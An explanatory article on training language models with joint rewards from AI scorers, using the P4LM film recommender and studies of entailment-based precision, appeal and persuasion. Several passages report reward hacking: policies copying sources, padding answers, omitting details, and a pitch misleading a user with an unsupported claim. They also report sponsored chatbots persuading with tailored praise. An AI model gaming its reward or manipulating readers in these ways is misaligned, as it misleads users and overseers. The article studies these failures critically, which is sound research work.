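# Joint rewards for precision, appeal and personalisation in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

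## How a language model is trained on scores from other models

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a language model using scores from other models. The model in training writes a text, one or more other models score it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring texts more probable. The scores can measure separate qualities, such as whether a text is true to its source, whether it is appealing, and whether it suits its reader. A joint reward combines these scores into a single number.

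*Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Chow and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a film recommender from Google Research that is also the source of much of the vocabulary. Given a user, a film and a description of the film, the system writes a short recommendation for that user, called a pitch. It is named P4LM after the four qualities its pitches are meant to have, which are precision, appeal, personalisation and preference relevance. Four scorers, models that each give a text a number for one quality, grade every pitch on these. The work appeared the next year at the first Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) as *Factual and Personalized Recommendation Language Modeling with Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024), with a rewritten abstract that replaced "precision" with "factual consistency"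 and "appeal" with "convincingness".

The model is trained on four scores rather than one partly because of a worry about plain imitation. A model that only learns to copy sample pitches can predict most of the next words from the film description alone, so it may ignore what it knows about the user and write everybody the same pitch. A single score is also easy to raise without writing a good pitch. Jeong and colleagues point out that a pitch that copies the film description, or says almost nothing, does very well on precision. They also wanted appeal to count only so far as it didn't make the pitch less accurate or harm the user's welfare, with pitches that give a film's real merits and drawbacks and not "persuasive distortions".

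### What the recommender works from

The source data is MovieLens 25M, a public dataset with ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users. Collaborative filtering, a standard recommender method, uses these ratings to learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each user and each film. It fits the vectors so that multiplying a user's vector by a film's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products predicts the user's rating of that film. Nobody labels the entries, but if one happens to track how violent a film is, a user with a large value in that entry will get high predicted ratings for violent films.

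The language model being trained, called the policy, receives the film description as ordinary text but receives the user only as a vector. Small three-layer networks called adapters map the user and film vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the system on sample pitches in two stages, first training the adapters alone with the language model frozen, then training everything together. Training everything together from the start had worked less well, presumably because the adapters begin untrained while the language model has already learned how to use its inputs.

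MovieLens has ratings but no pitches or descriptions of users' tastes, so the researchers generated these with PaLM2-L, a large Google model of the time. They prompted it to write a long plot description for each film in a subset with more than five ratings. For each user profile, they gave it up to five films the user had rated 4 or higher and up to five the user had rated lower, and asked for ten points about such a viewer. PaLM2-L then wrote the sample pitches from the plot descriptions and profiles.

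The ratings come from people, but a model wrote nearly all the text, including the text treated as the truth about a film. That text can be wrong. One description of *The Empire Strikes Back* in the study includes the destruction of the second Death Star and the death of Darth Vader, which happen in the next film in the series. A pitch that repeated this mistake would still match the description it was based on.

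### Turning comparisons into a score

Judges and reward models do most of the scoring in this field. A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts, with no special training. A reward model is trained on comparisons or ratings to output a score. Researchers often use a judge to compare many pairs of texts, then train a reward model on those comparisons.

Comparisons are the more usual raw material. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, reports that common practice is to train on rankings, with ratings often kept as extra information. But a verdict that pitch A is more convincing than pitch B is not yet a number for pitch A, and the training loop needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each text has a hidden score $s$, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their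 scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Suppose a reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the judge picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If the judge did pick A, the training loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, and the scores move a little further apart. If the judge picked B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and a larger correction pushes the score of A down and that of B up. Over many thousands of pairs the reward model learns which features of a text tend to win. (The formula printed in the 2023 paper has the losing text's score in the numerator. That is a slip, since the loss function beside it has the right order.)

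The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Jeong and colleagues set it by subtracting the average from every score. A negative appeal score then means only that a pitch is less appealing than average. They use Bradley-Terry for appeal and personalisation, and other methods for the remaining two scores.

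The Bradley-Terry model's suitability for text is less obvious than its popularity suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that it came from matching players in games and that the reasons for applying it to responses are unclear. A chess player meets many opponents, but a response is typically compared with very few others, so its score is mostly an estimate that the reward model extrapolates from similar texts.

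### From human feedback to AI feedback

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people make the comparisons. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, was the first effort to have a model make some of them. Its reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, and the method also had the model revise its own answers. Bai and colleagues did not test AI feedback directly against human feedback. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study first circulated in 2023, made that comparison. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those of the model it started from 71% of the time, compared with 73% for human feedback, and the two policies tied when compared directly. For helpful dialogue, the win rates over the starting model were 63% with AI feedback and 64% with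 human feedback. Evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless with AI feedback and 76% with human feedback. Some of the gain in summarisation came from longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the win rates from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, but the two methods still tied. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, which probably did as much as the win rates to spread the practice. Lambert reports that many new teams now skip human preference data, and that the balance between human and AI data behind the latest models is unknown.

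The study also shows how a judge produces a number. Lee and colleagues gave the judge a post and two candidate summaries, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as its answer. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write. The probabilities give a graded label, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other. Judges tend to favour one position, so the researchers ran every pair again in reversed order and averaged the results. The smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position after the swap in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%. They then trained a reward model on the averaged labels.

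A language model can also be trained on a judge's scores directly, without a reward model. The judge rates each new text from 1 to 10 during training, and the score is the average of the ten possible ratings, each weighted by the probability that the judge gives it. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the average is 7.5. The score is then rescaled to a range from −1 to 1. In one comparison, which used judges of the same size for both methods, human annotators preferred summaries from the direct version 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from texts the policy wrote before training, and the policy's new texts resemble those less and less as it changes. The drawback of the direct version is that a full language model has to grade every text the policy writes.

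### The training loop

Whatever produces the score, the loop around it is much the same. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the reward is zero until the text ends. In the film recommender, one round goes like this:

1. Draw a user and a film, and let the policy write a pitch token by token.
2. When the pitch is complete, run the four scorers on it and combine their scores into one reward $r$.
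3. For each token in the pitch, compute the direction in which to move the policy's parameters so that this token becomes more probable in its place.
4. Move the parameters in the sum of those directions, by an amount proportional to the reward.

This is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. With $x$ for the prompt (here the user and the film), $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $\pi$ for the policy, the average update is

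$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(r-b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline. Jeong and colleagues write the plain version, with no baseline. It works on average but it is noisy: if all rewards happen to be positive, every sampled pitch gets a push upwards, good or bad, and the better ones come out ahead only because their pushes are larger. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled text leaves the average update as it was and removes much of the noise. The quantity $r-b$ is the advantage, a measure of how much better a response did than expected. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a text more probable and a negative one makes them less so. Lee and colleagues trained a second network, a value model, to predict the reward and used its prediction as the baseline.

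The algorithm needs only a number from each scorer, so a classifier, a reward model and a prompted judge can all contribute to the same joint reward. That reward is given once, after the whole pitch is written, and in the plain version of the algorithm it applies equally to every token. If a pitch has eight good sentences and one that contains an invented fact, all nine are reinforced when the total is high enough. The policy can learn to leave out the invention only from many other pitches in which similar inventions came with lower totals.

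Much recent work uses a variant that gets its baseline more cheaply. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for training a model on mathematics. Its parent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a value model that is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and measures each against the rest:

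$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four pitches for the same user and film receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the fourth pitch more probable and the first two less probable, while the third has no effect. The method keeps a clipping rule from PPO, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability much further once it has moved a set distance within one round. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. They also note that comparing responses within a group suits reward models well, because these models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

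Dividing by the standard deviation can give small differences in reward as much influence as large ones. If the four rewards were 2.99, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.01, the advantages would be −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a gap of 0.02 points would produce an update about as large as a gap of five points did before. With a learned scorer, a gap that small may well be noise. Lambert describes a proposal by Liu and colleagues (2025) to drop the division, but notes that this gives less weight to hard prompts, where only one or two responses in the group succeed, even though the model can learn the most from these prompts.

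### The KL penalty

A policy that maximises a score will also find the texts that the scorer overrates. The standard guard is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the training objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a text, the penalty lowers that text's reward by $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$ points. Jeong and colleagues use this objective to keep the policy from overfitting to its scorers and losing the original model's general skill. Lee and colleagues describe the danger more concretely, as drift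 towards poor or unnatural language that the reward model rates highly.

The objective has an exact solution, and it is worth knowing because it shows what the training is aiming at. Hold the prompt fixed, treat the probability of each possible text as a free variable, require the probabilities to add up to one, and set the derivative to zero. What comes out is that $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ must equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every text. Taking exponentials gives

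$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output, gives the full derivation and shows that the solution is unique. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which the language-model literature largely rediscovered for itself.

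The best policy gives each text a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes this factor grow faster. Suppose the starting model writes a plain pitch 90% of the time and a gushing one 10% of the time, and the scorers give them rewards of 1 and 2. The gushing pitch's probability rises to only 11% with $\beta = 10$, but to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. A text that the starting model would never write stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training gets only part of the way to this optimum, since the policy's parameters cannot set every probability separately and training stops after a finite number of steps.

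The same arithmetic applies to the scorer's mistakes. At $\beta = 0.25$, a text that the scorer overrates by one point ends up with $e^4$, or about 55, times the odds it should have against any correctly scored text. A larger $\beta$ reduces that factor, but it reduces the effect of correctly awarded points just as much.

No single value of $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, is right for every setup. Shao and colleagues set it to 0.04, while Lee and colleagues set it to 0.05 and multiplied the reward by 0.95. These values aren't directly comparable, because the right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. GRPO also standardises the rewards first and then adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, whereas the older method subtracts the penalty from the reward.

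Many recent systems omit the KL penalty. Lambert links this change to the training of reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) is typical in that it drops the KL term and uses a rule-based program to check mathematical answers and assign rewards. Such a checker is hard to exploit, so drift from the starting model is mostly harmless. A scorer for appeal or personalisation has no correct answers to check against, and the clipping rule is a poor substitute for the penalty because it restrains each round of updates but doesn't limit the policy's total drift over thousands of rounds.

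## Precision: whether a text is supported by its source

Of the film recommender's four scores, precision comes closest to having a known correct answer, because the scorer can compare the pitch with the film description. Jeong and colleagues define precision as the probability that the description entails the pitch. One text entails another if someone who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. The probability comes from a classifier trained on pairs of texts labelled for whether the first entails the second.

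The study's description of *Frozen* tells of a queen, Elsa, who accidentally plunges her kingdom into eternal winter and later reunites with her sister. Three sentences show the possible verdicts:

- "A queen's magic traps her kingdom in winter" follows from the description, so it is supported.
- "The sisters never meet again" contradicts the description.
- "The film won two Academy Awards" is true, but nothing in the description bears on it, so it is unsupported.

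Only the probability of entailment enters the reward, so an unsupported sentence can cost a pitch as much as a contradicted one.

The idea came partly from work on summarising news. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a summariser with the logarithm of the entailment probability, whereas the film recommender uses the probability itself. The choice matters when other scores are added to the reward. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.3 points on the logarithmic scale but only 0.09 on the plain one. Because the plain score runs from 0 to 1, a pitch can lose at most one point (before weighting) for fabricated content, and a large enough gain in appeal can outweigh that loss.

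Older measures count shared words. ROUGE, the best known, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. An invented fact may change only a few words. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary called him Nigel, described him as leader of the rival party UKIP and reported that he had already been elected. It still scored 45.7 out of 100 on single-word overlap, about two-thirds of the 66.7 that an accurate summary received. The reference can also contain inventions. In this dataset of BBC articles, the reference is each article's introductory sentence, and annotators found that 77% of these sentences contained material the rest of the article didn't support.

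Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.16 to 0.20, while entailment scores correlated at 0.43, which is better but still only moderate. *FEQA* (2020), which proposes a rival measure based on question answering, reports no significant correlation for an entailment metric in most cases.

Those BBC summaries were single sentences, whereas a film pitch runs to several paragraphs. Much of a pitch is also opinion, such as "you'll love this movie", which no plot description strictly entails. The classifier returns one score for the whole pitch and doesn't show which sentence lowered it.

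### Supported, true and complete

Jeong and colleagues present the entailment score as a measure of truthfulness, but their own sample outputs show how much the two can differ. Each sample pairs a pitch from P4LM, the policy trained on all four scores, with one from a baseline trained only to imitate example pitches. The table compares a few statements from these pitches with both the description and the actual film.

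| Statement | Written by | Compared with the description | Compared with the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Cameron directed *Terminator 2* | Baseline | Unsupported | True |
| *Terminator 2* won two Academy Awards | Baseline | Unsupported | False (it won four) |
| A Terminator goes back in time to protect John Connor | Baseline | Contradicted | True |
| A human soldier protects John Connor | P4LM | Supported | False |
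| *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* is the fifth X-Men film | Baseline | Unsupported | False (it is the fourth) |
| Wolverine kills Stryker | P4LM | Supported | False |

The *Terminator 2* description gets the central plot point wrong. In it, humanity sends an experienced soldier to protect the boy, which is closer to the plot of the first film. The baseline gives the correct version, and a strict entailment score would penalise it for that, as it would for naming the director and the box-office takings. P4LM's output, which is one of the examples chosen to illustrate its high precision, repeats the mistake and adds that the soldier is Kyle Reese, a character from the first film whom the description never mentions.

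The *X-Men Origins* description is worse. In it, mutants led by Magneto defeat the heroes' team, but Magneto isn't in the film. Victor dies in the description, whereas in the film he survives and fights beside his brother at the end. The description also has captors torture Wolverine and coat his skeleton with metal, an operation he agrees to in the film. Finally, Wolverine kills Stryker in revenge, although the film shows Stryker alive for questioning after the credits begin. P4LM's pitch reproduces both plot paragraphs almost word for word, including all these errors.

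The same pitch also omits criticism of the film. The description reports mixed reviews and complaints about a clichéd story, which the baseline copies in full. P4LM leaves out the reviews and describes the film as "not predictable or formulaic". An entailment score should catch that claim, since it conflicts with the description, but it can't penalise the missing reviews. Jeong and colleagues wanted pitches to give a film's drawbacks as well as its merits. Precision doesn't ensure this, because a fully supported text can still be badly incomplete.

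It is still reasonable to treat unsupported facts as errors, because the scorer can't verify them and they have often been false. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material that systems added from outside the article was false. They nonetheless argued for allowing true additions that improve a summary, as when a sports report draws on knowledge of the game. The baseline's additions about *Terminator 2* are mostly true, which suggests that the rule penalises more true statements as models learn more about the world.

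The classifier doesn't apply the rule consistently either. Roit and colleagues describe an article that mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job. The summary called him the Irish Ambassador, a post they say he did hold. Of 39 summaries that human raters found unsupported, 28 had small additions of this kind, such as names, numbers and roles, and the classifier had passed most of them. This is likely because the classifier is itself a language model and passes a claim that matches information from its training, even when the source doesn't support it.

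### High scores from copying and from saying little

A text can get a perfect entailment score and still be useless. As Maynez and colleagues point out, a document always entails its own first sentence. The film recommender's other three scores were partly meant to prevent this, but didn't fully do so. Besides copying the *X-Men* plot, P4LM repeats so much of the description in its *Frozen* pitch that the printed version replaces the passage with a note that the plot is repeated. Jeong and colleagues think the policy probably learned to do this from the precision reward.

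Copying also makes systems hard to compare. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) finds that, among summarisers trained on a dataset of news headlines, those whose summaries share more words with the source score higher on every faithfulness metric tested. A higher score may therefore mean that a model makes fewer errors when it rephrases, or only that it rephrases less.

Omission is harder to notice. Roit and colleagues followed individual summaries through training and studied 60 whose verdict changed, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. For example, it reduced a statement that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter to a mention of the arrest. In another 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a vaguer one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

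Some of the shortening improved the summaries. Those from the largest policy, with 11 billion parameters, became about a fifth shorter. Human raters judged that the share capturing what mattered in the article rose from 62% before reinforcement learning to 78% after it, and the share that were concise rose from 35% to 61%. But the smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, collapsed into producing summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives a better KL penalty because it assigns lower probability to thin or copied summaries.

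Their human ratings also help to distinguish real improvement from exploitation of the classifier. The classifier passed 64% of summaries before reinforcement learning and 95% after it. Raters, who were told to reject any slight deviation, passed 27% before and 57% after. The classifier was far too lenient, but the gap between it and the raters grew only from 37 points to 38, so most of the gain seems to have been real. The film recommender's results are less reassuring. Among its versions trained on a single score, human raters gave the one trained on precision the lowest precision rating.

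### Checking one claim at a time

Most work from 2025 and 2026 splits a text into separate claims and checks each one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, bases its reward on VeriScore, an existing evaluation method. A language model lists the factual claims in an answer, a web search collects evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. If $F$ of $T$ claims are supported, factual precision is $F/T$.

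This brings the measure somewhat closer to testing whether a pitch is true, rather than whether a source supports it, because the source is now the web instead of a single description. Cameron's director credit would count in a pitch's favour, and an error about Stryker's death would probably count against it. However, the score now depends heavily on what the search returns and on any mistakes made by the model that reads the results.

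Even when a text is split into claims, a policy can score well by saying little, because one correct fact gives the same precision as fifty and is much easier to produce. Rewarding the number of correct facts can instead lead the policy to add irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

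Their reward therefore has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, w$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term grows with the number of supported claims, but each additional claim adds less. In the third term, $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, an answer that has 30 supported claims out of 40 and wins the comparison gets 0.73 + 0.03 + 0.10, or about 0.87.

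VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, too slow for a training loop that scores every text the policy writes. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 GPUs. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The table gives the averages. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

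| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, judge ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
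| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Inspection showed that the policy had padded its responses with general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Adding the judge's comparison to the reward lowered precision by a few points and brought the win rate back above 50%. The study's main model, which raised precision by 23.1 points and made 23% more supported claims, was trained with the precision and judge terms but with zero weight on detail. Raising that weight to 0.1 produced many more facts but also brought back the padding.

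Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims, which is a little surprising given the worry that this would favour short answers. The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. An answer with one correct claim scores only 0.5, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98, so the "precision" term already rewards some detail. An answer with no checkable claims, such as a pitch made up entirely of praise, scores zero.

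These measurements are all automatic. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. They used different models for scoring during training and for the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of one scorer. But both sets of models follow the same claim-checking procedure, so the final evaluation would not detect errors that the procedure misses.

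### Guards against short and empty answers

The other recent designs differ mainly in what they pay for an additional claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds up the correct claims and subtracts a fixed cost $\epsilon$ for every claim made:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if not. Including a claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being correct is above $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, chosen here for illustration, an answer with ten claims, eight of them correct, scores 3, while an answer with two correct claims and no others scores 1. The short, safe answer scores lower even without a separate bonus for detail, but the formula does not measure whether a claim is relevant. The policy also states its confidence in each claim. The update applies this reward only to the tokens that express the claims, so the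 reward does not act on the confidence figures.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures completeness more directly. It rewards an answer for making true claims and for covering a checklist of facts drawn up before training. A reward model for general quality and a penalty for excessive length discourage the policy from listing every fact it can produce. As with the film descriptions, the quality of the checklist is limited by the quality of its source.

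Other rewards lack such a term. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of a model's reasoning steps to the reward for a correct final answer, so ten sound steps score no higher than two. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with the VeriScore reward and with a binary reward, which gives the whole response a pass or a fail after checking it against retrieved documents. If a pass requires every claim to be right, responses with more claims are less likely to pass. When each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, ten claims are all right 60% of the time and thirty only 21%. The KL penalty would then be the main thing keeping answers from shrinking.

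In short question answering, the emptiest possible answer is a refusal. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the policy loses nothing by guessing, and *KARL* (2026) reports that this reward suppresses refusals entirely and leaves many false answers. A fixed reward for refusing, set between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer, is meant to correct this, but under GRPO it can make the policy refuse too often. Suppose a group of four responses to a hard question contains three wrong answers, worth 0, and one refusal. The refusal's advantage is 1.73 whether its reward is 0.1 or 0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. On hard questions, a small reward therefore pushes the policy towards refusing as strongly as a large one. Once the policy refuses every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, so the advantages are zero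 and learning stops.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for their answers, varies the reward for refusing by question. Before training, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ that the model answers a question correctly, and they set the basic reward for refusing at $1-p$. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time, refusing earns 0.2 and trying earns 0.8 on average. At 30%, refusing earns 0.7 and trying earns 0.3 on average. During training, a further deduction, recalculated for each batch of questions, lowers the reward for refusing. The estimate of $p$ also has a floor, for example 0.05, so that refusing earns slightly less than a right answer even on a question the model has never answered correctly.

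## Appeal: whether a text convinces

The appeal score rewards pitches that give people a reason to watch the film, which a factually accurate pitch may not do. Unlike accuracy, appeal can't be checked against the film description. Jeong and colleagues observe that it is partly subjective and may depend on style and eloquence. They trained a scorer to predict which of two pitches a language model would rate as more convincing, rather than defining appeal further.

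### The 2023 appeal scorer

PaLM2-L, the model that wrote the study's film descriptions, supplied both the pitches and the verdicts on them:

1. It received a film's title and description, with the instruction "Convince someone to watch this movie", and wrote a pitch.
2. It received the title and two pitches for the same film, explained which was more convincing, and then named its choice.
3. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, which gave them a scorer for any new pitch.

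The hidden score $s$ in the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier is here the pitch's appeal score.

The comparison prompt gave the film's title but not its description, so PaLM2-L could rely only on its own knowledge of the film to tell justified praise from invented claims. The prompt also asked which pitch would better persuade "the user" without saying anything about that user, so the score does not measure appeal to any particular person. The finished scorer takes the description as an input, but it learned from judgments PaLM2-L made without it.

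The prompts also fit poorly with the paper's stated aim. According to the introduction, a personalised recommender is not meant to "convince" users in the traditional sense but to set out an item's genuine merits, yet the instruction that produced the appeal data begins with the word "Convince". When human raters later checked the results, they rated how far they agreed that a pitch "sounds fluent and convincing", which mixes two qualities. The study did not measure whether anyone watched a film because of a pitch, or enjoyed the film.

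### Appeal and its near relations

Several other qualities overlap with appeal, and a pitch for *Frozen* could have any of them without being especially appealing:

- Usefulness is how far a text helps its reader choose well. "Some critics found *Frozen* predictable" is useful to a viewer who hates predictable films, but "*Frozen* will stay with you for weeks" is more appealing.
- Engagement is the attention a text attracts, which platforms measure in clicks, likes or minutes. "You won't believe what Elsa does to her sister" may get more clicks than "*Frozen* is a warm, funny story about two sisters", which makes the better case for the film.
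- Persuasion is a change in what the reader believes or does. "No finer film about sisters exists" may impress a judge and move nobody, whereas "Children can see *Frozen* free today" may fill the cinema without impressing any judge.
- Flattery praises or agrees with the reader. "The animation is superb" is praise for the film, and "Someone with your eye will see how superb the animation is" is praise for the reader.

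*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. It defines deception as manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. A scorer trained only to identify the more convincing pitch is not trained to score rational persuasion above manipulation or deception.

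### The case for rewarding appeal

Jeong and colleagues defend appeal as a means of helping users, not as good in itself. In their argument, roughly, the system recommends a film that has high value for the user, and the pitch describes it truthfully, including its drawbacks. A more convincing pitch makes the user more likely to accept the recommendation, and so to see a film they will enjoy. The other scores stop the pursuit of appeal from making the pitch less truthful or less suited to the user.

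If all of that holds, the conclusion is reasonable. A friend who persuades you to see a film you end up loving has done you a favour, as long as they didn't lie about it.

None of the four scores really tests whether the film suits the user. Precision compares the pitch with the film's description, and the appeal scorer has no information about the user. Personalisation and preference relevance do take the user into account, but in practice they grade the wording of a pitch for a film that the recommender has already chosen. Whether the film suits the user therefore depends on the recommender.

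One of the study's samples shows what can happen when the fit is imperfect. The viewer who received the *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* pitch dislikes predictable films and weak plots, according to their profile. The pitch calls the film "not predictable or formulaic", contradicting the film's description and denying a fault that this viewer would mind. Jeong and colleagues chose this example for its high personalisation and appeal scores, and they list the claim among the preferences that the pitch successfully addresses.

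The *Frozen* pitch is similar. Its viewer also dislikes predictable films, and the film's description includes criticism that it is predictable and its characters are underdeveloped. The pitch advertises "strong character development" and leaves out the predictability. In both cases, knowing the user's preferences made the text more attractive without making the film more suitable.

A seller may also pick the item for reasons unrelated to the user. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots instructed to promote sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for those books than for others. They also tailored the case for a book to the reader 65 points more often when it was sponsored, and attached caveats 55 points more often when it was not. These differences nearly vanished without an instruction to persuade. An appeal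 score would presumably favour the sponsored descriptions even when another book suited the reader better.

### Whether persuasive text stays true

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the premise about truth more directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had language models argue for political positions in conversations with British adults, and measured the participants' opinions before and after. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

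This procedure selects among a model's replies without retraining the model, but it favours high-scoring text in much the same way. With two open Llama models, it increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points and didn't measurably change persuasion.

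Pressure to persuade seems to make models less accurate, but the inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what makes them persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims mattered much more. The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with these claims, but they also got more of them wrong.

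If false claims persuade no better than true ones, the precision score in a joint reward could remove them with little loss of appeal. The scorer would have to identify the false claims, because readers are poor at doing so.

The evidence on readers comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Leading models of 2025 and early 2026 shifted opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. In a separate experiment, a model's effect on real charity donations was more than three times that of professional canvassers.

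The models' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers held them to human message lengths and typing speeds, and under those limits they only tied with the debaters. Participants mostly couldn't tell when the extra claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up". A scorer trained on reactions like these would learn very little about whether claims are true.

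Both studies measured conversations about politics, whereas a film pitch is a single message. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message by the same model. The models' effect in the later study's policy conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on an audience's preferences alone, with no separate score for accuracy. The title is their name for a trade-off in which models compete more successfully but behave worse.

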